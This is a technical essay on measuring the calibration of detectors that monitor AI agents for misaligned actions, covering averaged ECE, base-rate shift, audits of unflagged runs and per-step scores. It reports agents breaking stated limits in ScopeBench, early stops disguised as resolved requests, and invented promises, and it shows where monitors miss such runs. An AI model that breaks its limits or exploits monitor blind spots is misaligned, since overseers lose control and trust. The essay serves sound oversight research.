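The paper doesn't state where the 50 development examples came from. In seven of the nine combinations of method and task with Llama-3-70B, the published results fit the full set of completed runs exactly, so Fang and colleagues apparently didn't remove 50 runs from the test. Either the examples came from other tasks, or they stayed in the test and the thresholds were tuned partly on the runs used to evaluate them. On ALFWorld, 50 runs would be almost half the test set. Overlap could make the verdicts look better than they are, but it wouldn't affect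 ECE or PR-AUC, which don't depend on the chosen threshold.

A threshold tuned on one task is also of little use on another. With Llama-3-70B, Multi-step flags purchases that score above 0.01 but household runs only above 0.99. For users without labelled examples to tune a threshold, Fang and colleagues recommend InferAct-verb, which gives only a verdict. Its average Macro-F1 is 0.624, compared with 0.655 for InferAct-prob with tuned thresholds.

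## What is lost when calibration errors are averaged?

Papers use at least three figures as a detector's average calibration error. Suppose a researcher tests a detector on several tasks. Task *t* has *n*ₜ actions and an ECE of *E*ₜ, and the tasks have *N* actions in total.

- The plain mean adds up the *E*ₜ and divides by the number of tasks.
- The weighted mean multiplies each *E*ₜ by the task's share of the actions, *n*ₜ/*N*, and adds up the results.
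- The pooled ECE ignores the tasks, sorts all *N* actions into one set of bins and computes a single ECE.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, show how far apart these can be on the same data. They tested Laya, a small model that reads a text and picks one of several options, on 1,065 synthetic items in four groups. The groups differ in the type of question and the number of options. The pooled ECE was 0.073 and the plain mean was 0.143. The published group sizes give a weighted mean of 0.107. (These figures score Laya's confidence in the option it chose.)

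Papers use the usual names for these figures differently. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) uses "macro-averaging" for computing an error per image and taking the mean, and "micro-averaging" for pooling. But in *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), "macro-average calibration error" is the mean of the error on right predictions and the error on wrong ones, with no averaging over tasks.

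### Why pooling can't raise the error

For each task *t* and bin *m*, let *D*ₜₘ be the number of misaligned actions minus the sum of the scores. The ECE of the task is then the sum of |*D*ₜₘ| over the bins, divided by *n*ₜ. Pooling adds up the *D*ₜₘ of all tasks in a bin before taking the absolute value. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

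pooled ECE = (1/*N*) Σₘ |Σₜ *D*ₜₘ| ≤ (1/*N*) Σₘ Σₜ |*D*ₜₘ| = Σₜ (*n*ₜ/*N*) *E*ₜ.

The right-hand side is the weighted mean. The two are equal only if no bin combines tasks whose errors have opposite signs.

Here is an extreme case, in which a detector gives every action a score of 0.5:

| Set | Actions | Misaligned | *D* | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 100 | 70 | +20 | 0.20 |
| Household | 100 | 30 | −20 | 0.20 |
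| Both, pooled | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Both means are 0.20 and the pooled ECE is 0, although the detector is off by 20 percentage points on every action it scores.

The proof holds only if every task and the pooled set use the same bins. If a researcher chooses equal-mass bins separately for each task, the pooled ECE can exceed the weighted mean of the task ECEs. The inequality also doesn't always hold for the unweighted mean. If a task with 900 actions has an ECE of 0.30 and one with 100 actions has an ECE of 0, the unweighted mean is 0.15 but the pooled ECE is 0.27.

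### Which question each figure answers

The pooled ECE measures how far off a score is, on average, for someone who sees the score but doesn't know the task. The weighted mean measures the same thing for someone who also knows the task, so it replaces P(*Y* = 1 | *c*) in the definition of ECE with P(*Y* = 1 | *c*, task). The plain mean gives every task the same influence, whatever its size. It suits a developer who wants to know how well calibrated the detector would be on a new task, as long as the tested tasks are a fair sample of those that might come up.

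Pooling is the right choice if software applies one threshold to all actions and the mix of tasks in use is known, stable and the same as in the test. In the example, a team that reviews alerts from both tasks in a single queue could take 0.5 at face value. If shopping grew to 90% of the actions, though, the share of misaligned actions would rise to 0.66 and the pooled ECE to 0.16, with no change in how the detector behaves on either task. The mix in a test set often just reflects how many runs the researchers could collect. (Pooling steps from different stages of a run raises the same problem.)

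Even when the mix of tasks is stable, ignoring the task can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, so the threshold for blocking an action is 0.6. Software that relies on the score of 0.5 lets all 200 actions through and misses 100 misaligned ones, for a loss of 100. With scores of 0.7 for shopping actions and 0.3 for household actions, it would block only the shopping actions. The loss would then be 75, from 30 false alarms at 1.5 each and 30 misses.

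### What a mean of ECEs hides

The first thing lost is the direction of the error, meaning whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A single ECE already omits this, and averaging over tasks mixes the errors further. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy on six sets of questions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same mean ECE, 0.10 and 0.09, but averaged over the six sets, o3's confidence was 9 percentage points too low and Gemini's was 3 points too high.

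We should also expect calibration errors to have opposite signs on different tasks. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In one set of questions, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. For one year, their average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence responds to difficulty, but less than accuracy does. If misalignment detectors behave the same way, pooling an easy task with a hard one will make them look better calibrated than they are on either.

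One of the six sets is similar to a detector's task, because the models had to rate answers they hadn't written, about half of them fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, but 52% were correct. On questions from the SAT English test, its confidence was 83% and its accuracy was 99%.

A mean also hides where on the confidence scale the errors are. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested how well five open models detect their own errors on seven tasks. Qwen3 4B had similar ECEs on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage (0.149), and on trivia questions with retrieved documents (0.158). On BoolQ, its average confidence was at least 0.94 in all ten bins, but only 55% of the answers in the lowest bin were right. On the trivia questions, its average confidence was 0.000 in the lowest bin, where 22% of the answers were right, and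 0.995 in the third-lowest, where 51% were. Discarding answers with very low confidence would therefore lose some correct trivia answers but have little effect on BoolQ, where the model rarely gives low confidence.

The mean hides the spread over tasks and the worst case too. Qwen3 4B's average of 0.163 covers values from 0.069 on school mathematics to 0.255 on trivia without documents. For four tasks, Xie and colleagues took the probability of the label that the model chose. For the other three, the model wrote an answer, and they asked it whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The last two columns average these groups separately:

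| Model | Average ECE | Best task | Worst task | Chosen label (4 tasks) | Self-evaluation (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.163 | 0.069 | 0.255 | 0.165 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.116 | 0.026 | 0.181 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| GLM4 9B | **0.111** | 0.016 | 0.315 | 0.041 | 0.205 |

GLM4 9B has the lowest average calibration error of the five models, but its highest error on any task is far above Qwen3 30B's highest. It leads on average because four of the seven tasks use the probability of a label, and it does very well on those. On self-evaluation, which is closer to what a misalignment detector does, its error is almost twice Qwen3 30B's. If the two kinds of task had equal weight, Qwen3 30B would have the lower average error, at 0.115 compared with 0.123 for GLM4 9B.

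The range is wider still in Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. They asked models to rate texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, such as politeness or hawkishness about monetary policy, and to state the probability that each rating was within a set distance of the human rating. GPT-5-mini's ECE averaged 0.466, but it was 0.077 for offensiveness and 0.780 for hate speech. Offensiveness had the smallest sample, 291 texts, so weighting by sample size would raise the average to 0.50 or slightly more.

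### How to compare two detectors

Tasks differ so much in difficulty that two detectors' average ECEs are hard to compare unless both detectors judged the same runs. If they did, a researcher can subtract one detector's ECE from the other's on each task and average the results. This gives the same value as subtracting one average from the other, but usually with much less uncertainty, because a task that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other.

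The per-task results of Wang, Deng and Yang allow a paired comparison of GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's average ECE is 0.342, which is 0.124 lower than GPT-5-mini's, and it has the lower ECE on 12 of the 14 qualities. Treating the two lists of 14 values as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the difference from −0.015 to 0.263, which includes zero and so doesn't show which model is better calibrated. Using the 14 paired differences gives an interval from 0.060 to 0.188, which favors GPT-5-nano. This second interval is too narrow, because some of the qualities come from the same dataset and aren't independent.

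That interval reflects variation between tasks, so it is relevant to how the models would compare on other qualities of this kind. A researcher needs a paired bootstrap to find out whether the difference on the tested tasks is due to chance. This method computes both detectors' ECEs on each resampled set of runs and records the difference. Khan and Misri did this for single items, comparing Laya before and after recalibration. The separate intervals for its mean ECE, 0.127 to 0.184 before and 0.068 to 0.127 after, share an endpoint. The paired reduction was 0.069, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.085. They note that this interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the recalibration.

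Pairing doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) treats errors in estimating ECE as a minor concern when only differences matter. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) warns that the bias may differ between models. For detectors, it is safer to assume that it does, since noise favours a detector that always gives the same score over a calibrated one that uses several scores.

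Averaging over tasks doesn't remove the bias either, since noise pushes every task's ECE upward. By the approximation for equally filled bins, a calibrated detector tested on ten tasks of 100 actions has a mean ECE of about 0.10 and a pooled ECE of about 0.03. A mean well above the pooled ECE therefore doesn't prove that errors cancelled. In Khan and Misri's test, two of the four groups, which supply half the weight of the plain mean, had an ECE that a calibrated model could easily reach by chance, and one of them had only 25 items. Errors did cancel in this test, however, since the model was overconfident by 0.225 on questions with twelve options, where chance would rarely produce an ECE above 0.036.

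### A constant baseline for each task

With several tasks, the constant detector used as a baseline needs a separate constant for each task. In the shopping and household example, this means a score of 0.7 for every purchase and 0.3 for every household action:

| Detector | Pooled ECE | Mean ECE | Brier score | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
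| One constant per task | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The constants for each task have an ECE of 0 however researchers average it. Their pooled AUROC is 0.70 because misaligned actions are more common in the task with the higher score. This looks like moderate discrimination, but every action within a task gets the same score. A detector that only recognises which task it is looking at could get the same results, so researchers should check a detector's Brier score and AUROC within each task.

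To let readers make these checks, a paper should include a table with one row per task, giving the number of runs, the base rate, the ECE, the signed error, and the Brier scores of the detector and the constant. Readers can also use such a table to catch mistakes in reported averages. For example, Wang, Deng and Yang report an average ECE of 0.408 for GPT-5-nano over nine datasets in their text, but the values in their table average 0.403.

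### Requiring calibration in every group

A developer can require calibration in each group instead of averaging over groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with unfairness, such as when a lender's predictions are right on average for a disadvantaged community but too low for its creditworthy members. A predictor is α-multicalibrated for a chosen family of groups if, in every group and at every score, the score is within α of the true frequency, apart from a small fraction of cases. The groups may overlap. For a misalignment detector, they could include all purchases, all runs by one agent, and all runs with more than twenty steps.

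The detector that scores everything 0.5 fails this test for any α below 0.20 if the family includes the shopping runs. It also fails multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement described in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), under which only the average score in each group has to match the group's base rate.

Calibration in every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require it only in groups that are large enough and that a simple computation can identify from the data. They prove that a developer can adjust any predictor to be multicalibrated without making it less accurate, as measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. Multicalibration still doesn't ensure discrimination within a group, since a constant score can be calibrated there too.

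The choice of groups matters because errors can cancel within a group just as they do in pooled data. Laya was underconfident by only 0.05 on questions with three to five options. Within that group, it was underconfident by 0.22 on Japanese texts and overconfident by 0.15 on Arabic ones.

*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) summarises multicalibration in one number by taking the largest error over all groups and score levels instead of a mean. It adds up the errors in a group without dividing by the group's size, so 20 actions with a gap of 0.50 count for less than 1,000 actions with a gap of 0.02. A developer who worries about rare but serious tasks would need to divide by group size, which would make the result much noisier.

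### When a single figure is enough

A developer choosing one default detector for unknown future tasks needs to combine the results, and a mean fixed in advance is harder to manipulate than a free choice among dozens of values. Supporters of any of the three methods that Fang and colleagues tested could find a favourable comparison among the 27 ECEs.

A very low mean also limits the worst case. ECE can't be negative, so no task's ECE can exceed the plain mean times the number of tasks. If the mean over seven tasks is 0.02, no task exceeds 0.14. For Qwen3 4B, whose mean is 0.163, the limit is 1.14, which is uninformative because ECE can't exceed 1. A high mean shows that at least one task has an ECE at least that high. A low pooled ECE doesn't limit the error on individual tasks, because it can be 0 while every task has a large error.

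Most published averages are neither very low nor very high, so a developer can't use them to decide how to treat a detector's score on a particular task. Someone who deploys a detector only for shopping needs its results on shopping tasks, even if they are noisier than the average.

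## What happens when misaligned actions are rarer in use than in the test?

Researchers include many misaligned actions in their tests because a test with only a handful couldn't show whether a detector catches them. The share in ordinary use may be far lower than the 75% in Mohammadi's test or the 44% in MisActBench. A calibration error measured at one base rate doesn't apply at another, even if the detector behaves the same way.

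### Five detectors on a support desk

Mohammadi started from a script that handles refund requests correctly. A program then changed one step of a correct run, for example by deleting the eligibility check, and replayed the run, so every faulty run has a clean original for comparison. The test has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six types of fault.

Five detectors judged all 400 runs. One consists of eight hand-written rules. Three use the same 14-billion-parameter model: one reads only the request and the final reply, one checks every step, and one takes a majority vote over three such checks. The last uses an 8-billion-parameter model to check every step.

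The paired difference in the table is the share of faulty runs that a detector flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. It is 0 if the faults make no difference to the verdicts. The ECE compares a detector's confidence in its verdicts with their accuracy.

| Detector | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 67% | 0% | +0.602 | 0.075 |
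| 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.163 | 0.253 |
| 14B, every step | 86% | 0% | +0.829 | 0.033 |
| 14B, majority of three | 84% | 1% | +0.813 | 0.084 |
| 8B, every step | 99% | 100% | −0.012 | 0.148 |

The 8B detector can't tell faulty runs from clean ones, yet its ECE is much lower than that of the reply-only detector, which can do so a little. The 8B detector answers "faulty" with a confidence of about 0.90 for almost every run and is right for 297 of the 400, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by only about 0.15. The reply-only detector labels some runs faulty and others clean, but it is right for only 251.

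The 8B detector scored better because of the share of faulty runs in the test. With the same behaviour, its ECE would have been close to 0 if 90% of the runs had been faulty, and near 0.85 if 5% had been.

### The same detectors with 5% faulty runs

Mohammadi warns that the study's ECE, precision and Brier scores aren't the values to expect in deployment, and recalculates precision for a stream in which 5% of runs are faulty. Readers can do the same for the Brier score, because the study reports it separately for faulty and clean runs. At base rate *b*, the overall score is *b* times the first figure plus 1 − *b* times the second. (It makes no difference here whether a detector reports verdict confidence or misalignment probability, since the squared error is the same for both.) The Brier scores below and the precision at 75% are arithmetic on the published figures:

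| Detector | Precision, 75% faulty | Precision, 5% faulty | Brier, 75% faulty | Brier, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 14B, reply only | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 14B, every step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 14B, majority of three | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 8B, every step | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Constant at the base rate | – | – | 0.19 | 0.05 |

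An alert from the reply-only detector is correct 85% of the time in the test but 9% of the time in the stream, even though the detector flags the same share of faulty runs and the same share of clean runs in both.

At 75%, the 8B detector beats the reply-only detector on the Brier score too, so you can't see the problem from a proper score alone. You can see it by comparing each detector with the constant, which scores better than both. At 5%, only the two 14B detectors that read every step beat the constant.

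The two perfect precision figures are based on only 100 clean runs. Having no false alarms in that many runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, precision in the stream would fall to 0.49 for the rules and 0.55 for the step-by-step detector.

A lower base rate can also worsen a detector's calibration while improving its accuracy. The published scores imply that the rules report a confidence of 0.95 when they flag a run and 0.60 when they pass one. In the test, half of the runs they pass are clean, so 0.60 is too high by only 0.10. If 5% of runs were faulty, 98% of the passed runs would be clean, and 0.60 would be much too low. Accuracy would rise from 75% to 98%, but the ECE would also rise, from 0.075 to about 0.37.

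### Correcting the scores

If we know both base rates, we can correct misalignment probabilities with Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use odds, which are a probability divided by 1 minus that probability. For an action with score *s*, the theorem gives

P(misaligned | *s*) / P(aligned | *s*) = [P(*s* | misaligned) / P(*s* | aligned)] × [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

The first factor on the right compares how often misaligned and aligned actions get this score. Suppose it stays the same while the base rate changes from *b* to *b*′. Then only the second factor changes, and

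new odds = old odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

In a test where half the actions are misaligned, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the action is misaligned. If 1% of actions are misaligned in use, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The odds for that score then fall from 9 to 9/99, a probability of 0.083, so 11 out of 12 alerts with that score would be false.

The correction is an old one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, mention case-control studies, where researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include, as a typical case in which the training data don't have the real proportions. The table applies the correction to other calibrated scores from a test with a base rate of 50%:

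| Score in the test | At 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

If misaligned actions make up half of the test but only 1% of actions in use, a calibrated test score of 0.99 corresponds to a 50% chance that an action in use is misaligned, and a score of 0.999 to a chance of about 91%. Checking that a detector gets this difference right takes a lot of data. Among 100 test actions that score 0.99, we expect one to be aligned, and among 100 that score 0.999, there will usually be none, so a few hundred actions are hardly enough to distinguish the two scores.

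The correction also assumes that the original scores were calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a calibration error keeps its size in log odds when the base rate changes, though it may grow or shrink as a probability. That paper is about medical classifiers, but the same holds for Mohammadi's 8B detector. It gives most flagged runs a score of 0.90 (odds of 9), but about 75% of them are faulty (odds of 3). At a base rate of 5%, the corrected score is 0.14 and the true frequency is 0.05, so the odds are still three times too high. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before anyone uses them to estimate a new base rate.

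### Finding the two base rates

For a classifier trained on labelled actions, the old base rate is the share of misaligned actions in the training data, unless the developer weighted the classes differently. In that case the weights determine the base rate, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains. Developers often balance the classes when one of them is rare. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular balancing method, describes a 2022 study of logistic regression by Goorbergh and colleagues in which three ways of balancing the data all produced models that strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class. These models had no better AUROC than models trained on the original data, and moving the decision threshold would have improved the balance between false positives and false negatives just as much. The review also cites simulations in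 which recalibration couldn't always correct the probabilities.

When a developer only prompts a language model to judge runs, there is no training set with a known share of misaligned actions. The developer first has to match the model's scores to frequencies in a labelled test, and then use that test's base rate as the old base rate.

The new base rate is harder to find, because nobody has labelled the actions in use. It can be estimated from how often the detector raises an alert. Let *r* be the share of misaligned actions that the detector flags, *a* the share of aligned actions that it flags, and *F* the share of all actions in use that it flags. The formula for correcting annotators' mistakes, with the detector in the place of the annotator, then gives

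*b*′ = (*F* − *a*)/(*r* − *a*).

When misalignment is rare, this estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If Mohammadi's step-by-step 14B detector flagged 4% of runs in use, a false-alarm rate of 0, as observed in the test, would mean that about 4.7% of runs are faulty. A rate of 3.6%, which the test can't rule out, would mean that 0.5% are. The formula is useless for the 8B detector because *r* and *a* are almost equal.

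### When misaligned actions also look different

The correction works only if misaligned actions look the same in use as in the test, and aligned actions do too. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change only in how common each class is prior probability shift. It distinguishes this from other changes, such as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each class given the input doesn't. The corrected scores depend on more than the new base rate. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) presents eight sets of corrected probabilities, based on different methods and assumptions, for an example in which the base rate rises from 1% to 5%.

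Direct evidence shows that the assumption can fail for agents. Mohammadi also let a 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 support requests itself. The rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, whereas early stopping accounts for only a sixth of the faults in the main test.

| | Main test | Agent's own runs |
|---|---|---|
| Early stops flagged | 44 of 50 | 6 of 13 |
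| Clean runs flagged | 0 of 141 | 4 of 47 |

These figures come from a later rerun of the step-by-step 14B detector, which included some extra clean runs. The seven early stops it missed all ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had resolved the request. The test contains no such runs, because its early stops end with the agent saying it is still looking into the request.

Taking the rates from the agent's own runs at face value, about 22% of alerts would be right at a base rate of 5%, instead of all of them. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are small and some of the alerts counted as false may have been correct. The four clean runs that the detector flagged each repeated a call, which the rules can't recognise as a fault.

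A change in the mix of faults can also break the assumption, even if each type of fault looks the same as before. The step-by-step detector flags every skipped eligibility check but only 18% of invented promises. If most faults in use were invented promises, a run the detector passed would be more likely to be faulty than the correction implies. A developer who knows the new shares can treat each type of fault as its own class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a general rule for multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

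Some tests raise the base rate by changing the situation the agent faces. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 hacking tasks with stated limits, such as not changing who owns a support ticket. Agents could complete each task only by breaking its limits, and they did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for situations where a permitted route exists. Violations in such situations would probably be rarer, but they might also look different, since an agent with a permitted route has less reason to look for a forbidden one.

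### Why ECE is small when misalignment is rare

Consider an invented detector that scores 10,000 actions, of which 100 are misaligned:

| Score | Actions | Expected misaligned | Observed misaligned | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 99 | 60 | 0.0039 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 0.0050 |

The detector has a low ECE of 0.009, even though only 40% of the alerts it scores 0.90 are right and it gives 60 of the 100 misaligned actions its lowest score. The 100 high scores make up 1% of the actions, so they can add at most 0.01 to the ECE, however wrong they are. A detector that scored every action 0 would have an ECE of only 0.01.

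ECE also gives too little weight to errors in small probabilities. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (*TCE*, 2023) compare a score of 0.49 where the true frequency is 0.50 with a score of 0.0001 where it is 0.01. The gaps are almost identical, 0.01 and 0.0099. But in a million actions, the second score would predict 100 misaligned actions where there are 10,000. Matsubara and colleagues add that the base rate can drift during use, and someone who tracks only the calibration error then can't tell whether the detector or the base rate has changed.

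Their alternative, test-based calibration error (TCE), is the percentage of scores that differ significantly from the observed frequency in their bin, according to a statistical test. It ranges from 0 to 100 whatever the base rate. Its weakness is that it depends on the amount of data, because the significance test does. At the usual 5% level, both scores in the table differ significantly from the observed frequencies, so TCE is 100. With a tenth as many actions in the same proportions, a rate of 6 misaligned actions in 990 no longer differs significantly from 1%, and TCE drops to 1.

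When misalignment is rare, reporting the flagged actions separately is more informative. In the example, a paper would report that the detector flagged 100 actions with an average score of 0.90 and that 40 of them were misaligned. For the unflagged actions, expected and observed counts are easier to interpret than a gap of 0.004. The detector predicted 99 misaligned actions, and there were 60. If the paper also gives the number of misaligned and aligned actions at each score, readers can recalculate all of these figures for their own base rate.

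### Reviewing only the flagged actions

All these figures require labels for actions that the detector didn't flag. In practice, people often review only the alerts. A team that did so in the example would find the 40 misaligned actions among the 100 alerts but not the 60 that the detector missed, so the detector would appear to catch every misaligned action.

The solution is to review a random sample of the unflagged actions and weight each reviewed action by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose the team reviews all 100 alerts and a random 5% of the other 9,900 actions, which is 495. It would find about 3 misaligned actions in the sample, each with a weight of 20, which gives the correct total of 60 among the unflagged actions. Without the weights, the ECE for the 595 reviewed actions would be 0.087, almost ten times too high, because alerts are heavily overrepresented.

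The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. If the sample contains 3 misaligned actions, a 95% interval for the total number missed runs from about 12 to 175, so the detector may catch from 19% to 77% of misaligned actions. The team could sample more heavily from unflagged actions with higher scores, where misses are more likely, as long as it records each action's chance of selection. If reviewers pick runs that look interesting, the team won't know those chances and can't correct the estimate by weighting.

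OpenAI sends an AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its first screening stage doesn't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company does this because it is still assessing whether that stage catches unknown forms of misalignment, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports.

Caldwell and colleagues used a weighted audit to check their own detector, a language model that reads the whole run and gives a verdict without a probability. Their agents completed 1,440 runs with stated limits. In 227 of these the agent handed in a secret code that it could obtain only by breaking the limits, so these runs needed no further judgment. The detector judged the other 1,213 and flagged 331. An expert who couldn't see the verdicts then labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs:

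| Verdict | Runs | Audited | Violations found | Weight per audited run | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 331 | 50 | 36 | 6.62 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 882 | 50 | 0 | 17.64 | 0 |

In the raw sample, the detector passed 50 of the 64 clean runs, a specificity of 78%. The sample contained too many flagged runs. Correcting for this with the weights raises specificity to 882/(882 + 93), or 90.5%, and lowers the estimated base rate from 36% to 20%.

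Caldwell and colleagues had tested the same detector on 100 earlier runs, 74 of which a panel of five annotators judged to be violations. On those runs, its precision was 89% and its specificity 65%. In the audit, its specificity was much better, but its precision was only 72% because violations were rarer. Specificity doesn't depend on the base rate, which is why Mohammadi puts it first among the study's measures, together with recall. But it does depend on which clean runs the set contains. In the earlier set, eight of the nine false alarms were runs that one or two annotators had also considered violations. The detector's specificity would have been higher on a set with fewer of these borderline runs.

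The expert found no violations in the 50 unflagged runs they checked, so the measured recall is 100%. But the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate among unflagged runs extends to about 7%. If the rate were that high, the detector would have missed about 63 violations in the 882 unflagged runs, and its recall would be 79%.

Caldwell and colleagues also used the audited rates to correct the estimate for each agent, with the formula for *b*′ given above. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated share of runs with violations falls from 66% to 62%. The correction fails for Trinity-Large-Thinking, the agent with the fewest violations. The detector flagged 9.3% of the runs it judged, slightly less than its overall false-alarm rate of 9.5%, so the formula gives a negative number, which Caldwell and colleagues round up to 0. This treats all 16 flagged runs as false alarms, although the false-alarm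 rate comes from eight agents combined and may be lower for this one. Reading those 16 runs would be a more reliable way to find out how many contain violations.

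## Does calibration on single steps carry over to whole runs?

A detector that follows an agent through a run can estimate the probability that the current step is wrong, which software needs in order to veto single clicks. It can also estimate the probability that the run will end badly, which a user needs in order to decide whether to leave the agent unattended. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the step scores to get a probability for the run can give a badly wrong result, even if every step score is perfectly calibrated.

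### Two steps and one coin

Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds only if both do, and one flip of a fair coin decides the outcome of both steps. Agent A succeeds at both steps on heads and fails both on tails, while agent B succeeds at only the first step on heads and only the second on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 0.5 for every step is calibrated for both agents. Multiplying the two scores gives the run a 0.25 chance of success, but half of agent A's runs succeed and none of agent B's do.

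For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 for agent A, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and −1 for agent B, which gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The product is right only if ρ is 0. Both agents have the same step scores, so no other way of combining the scores could be right for both agents either.

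The error from multiplying per-step success rates can be larger when a run has more steps. For twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product is 0.36. The actual share of successful runs would be 95% if all twenty steps always fail together, and zero if every run has exactly one failed step.

Multiplying step scores gives the probability that a whole run succeeds if each score is the probability that its step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. A calibrated step score may not equal this probability, because calibration averages over all runs, including those in which an earlier step failed.

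### Clustered errors and overconfident scores

If errors cluster in the same runs, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the probability of a run without errors. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planning program can compute how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that distance. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the first 20 steps' success rates was 0.49, but the actual probability of 20 steps without an error was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27.

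Overconfident step scores instead raise the product, and their effect can be much larger. In another test, Qwen2.5-32B answered questions in groups of four, with 150 groups in each of four conditions. In one condition, it answered four maths questions in a single conversation. The product of its stated confidences averaged 0.84, the product of its actual accuracies was 0.37, and it got all four answers right in 42% of groups. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.47, while ignoring dependence between the answers lowered it by only 0.05. Across the four conditions, ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for groups.

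### What counts as a successful step

In the coin example, each step is judged by its own goal. A researcher could instead count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed after it. Agent B's first step then always fails, because even on heads the second step will fail. A score of 0.5 for that step is no longer calibrated, so the example no longer works. However, nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating whether the run will succeed.

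The measured dependence between steps also varies with how a successful step is defined. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, the average correlation between a step's success and an error-free run up to that point was 0.04 when a step only had to avoid moving away from the goal, and 0.40 when it had to make progress.

### Combining the scores of many steps

The maximum, mean, minimum and product of the step scores differ more as runs get longer. In this invented example, one step has a 0.50 chance of being right and every other step has a 0.95 chance:

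| Steps | Maximum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The mean rises with length because the doubtful step is averaged with more good ones. Even without the doubtful step, the product would fall from 0.77 for five steps to 0.36 for twenty and 0.08 for fifty.

If a single bad step spoils the run, the run can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step. If the step scores are accurate, the minimum score is therefore an upper bound on the run's probability of success, and the mean and maximum are too high unless all the steps have the same score. The product of the scores is exact if the steps are also independent. The minimum is sensitive to noise, because at least one of fifty noisy scores is likely to be much too low.

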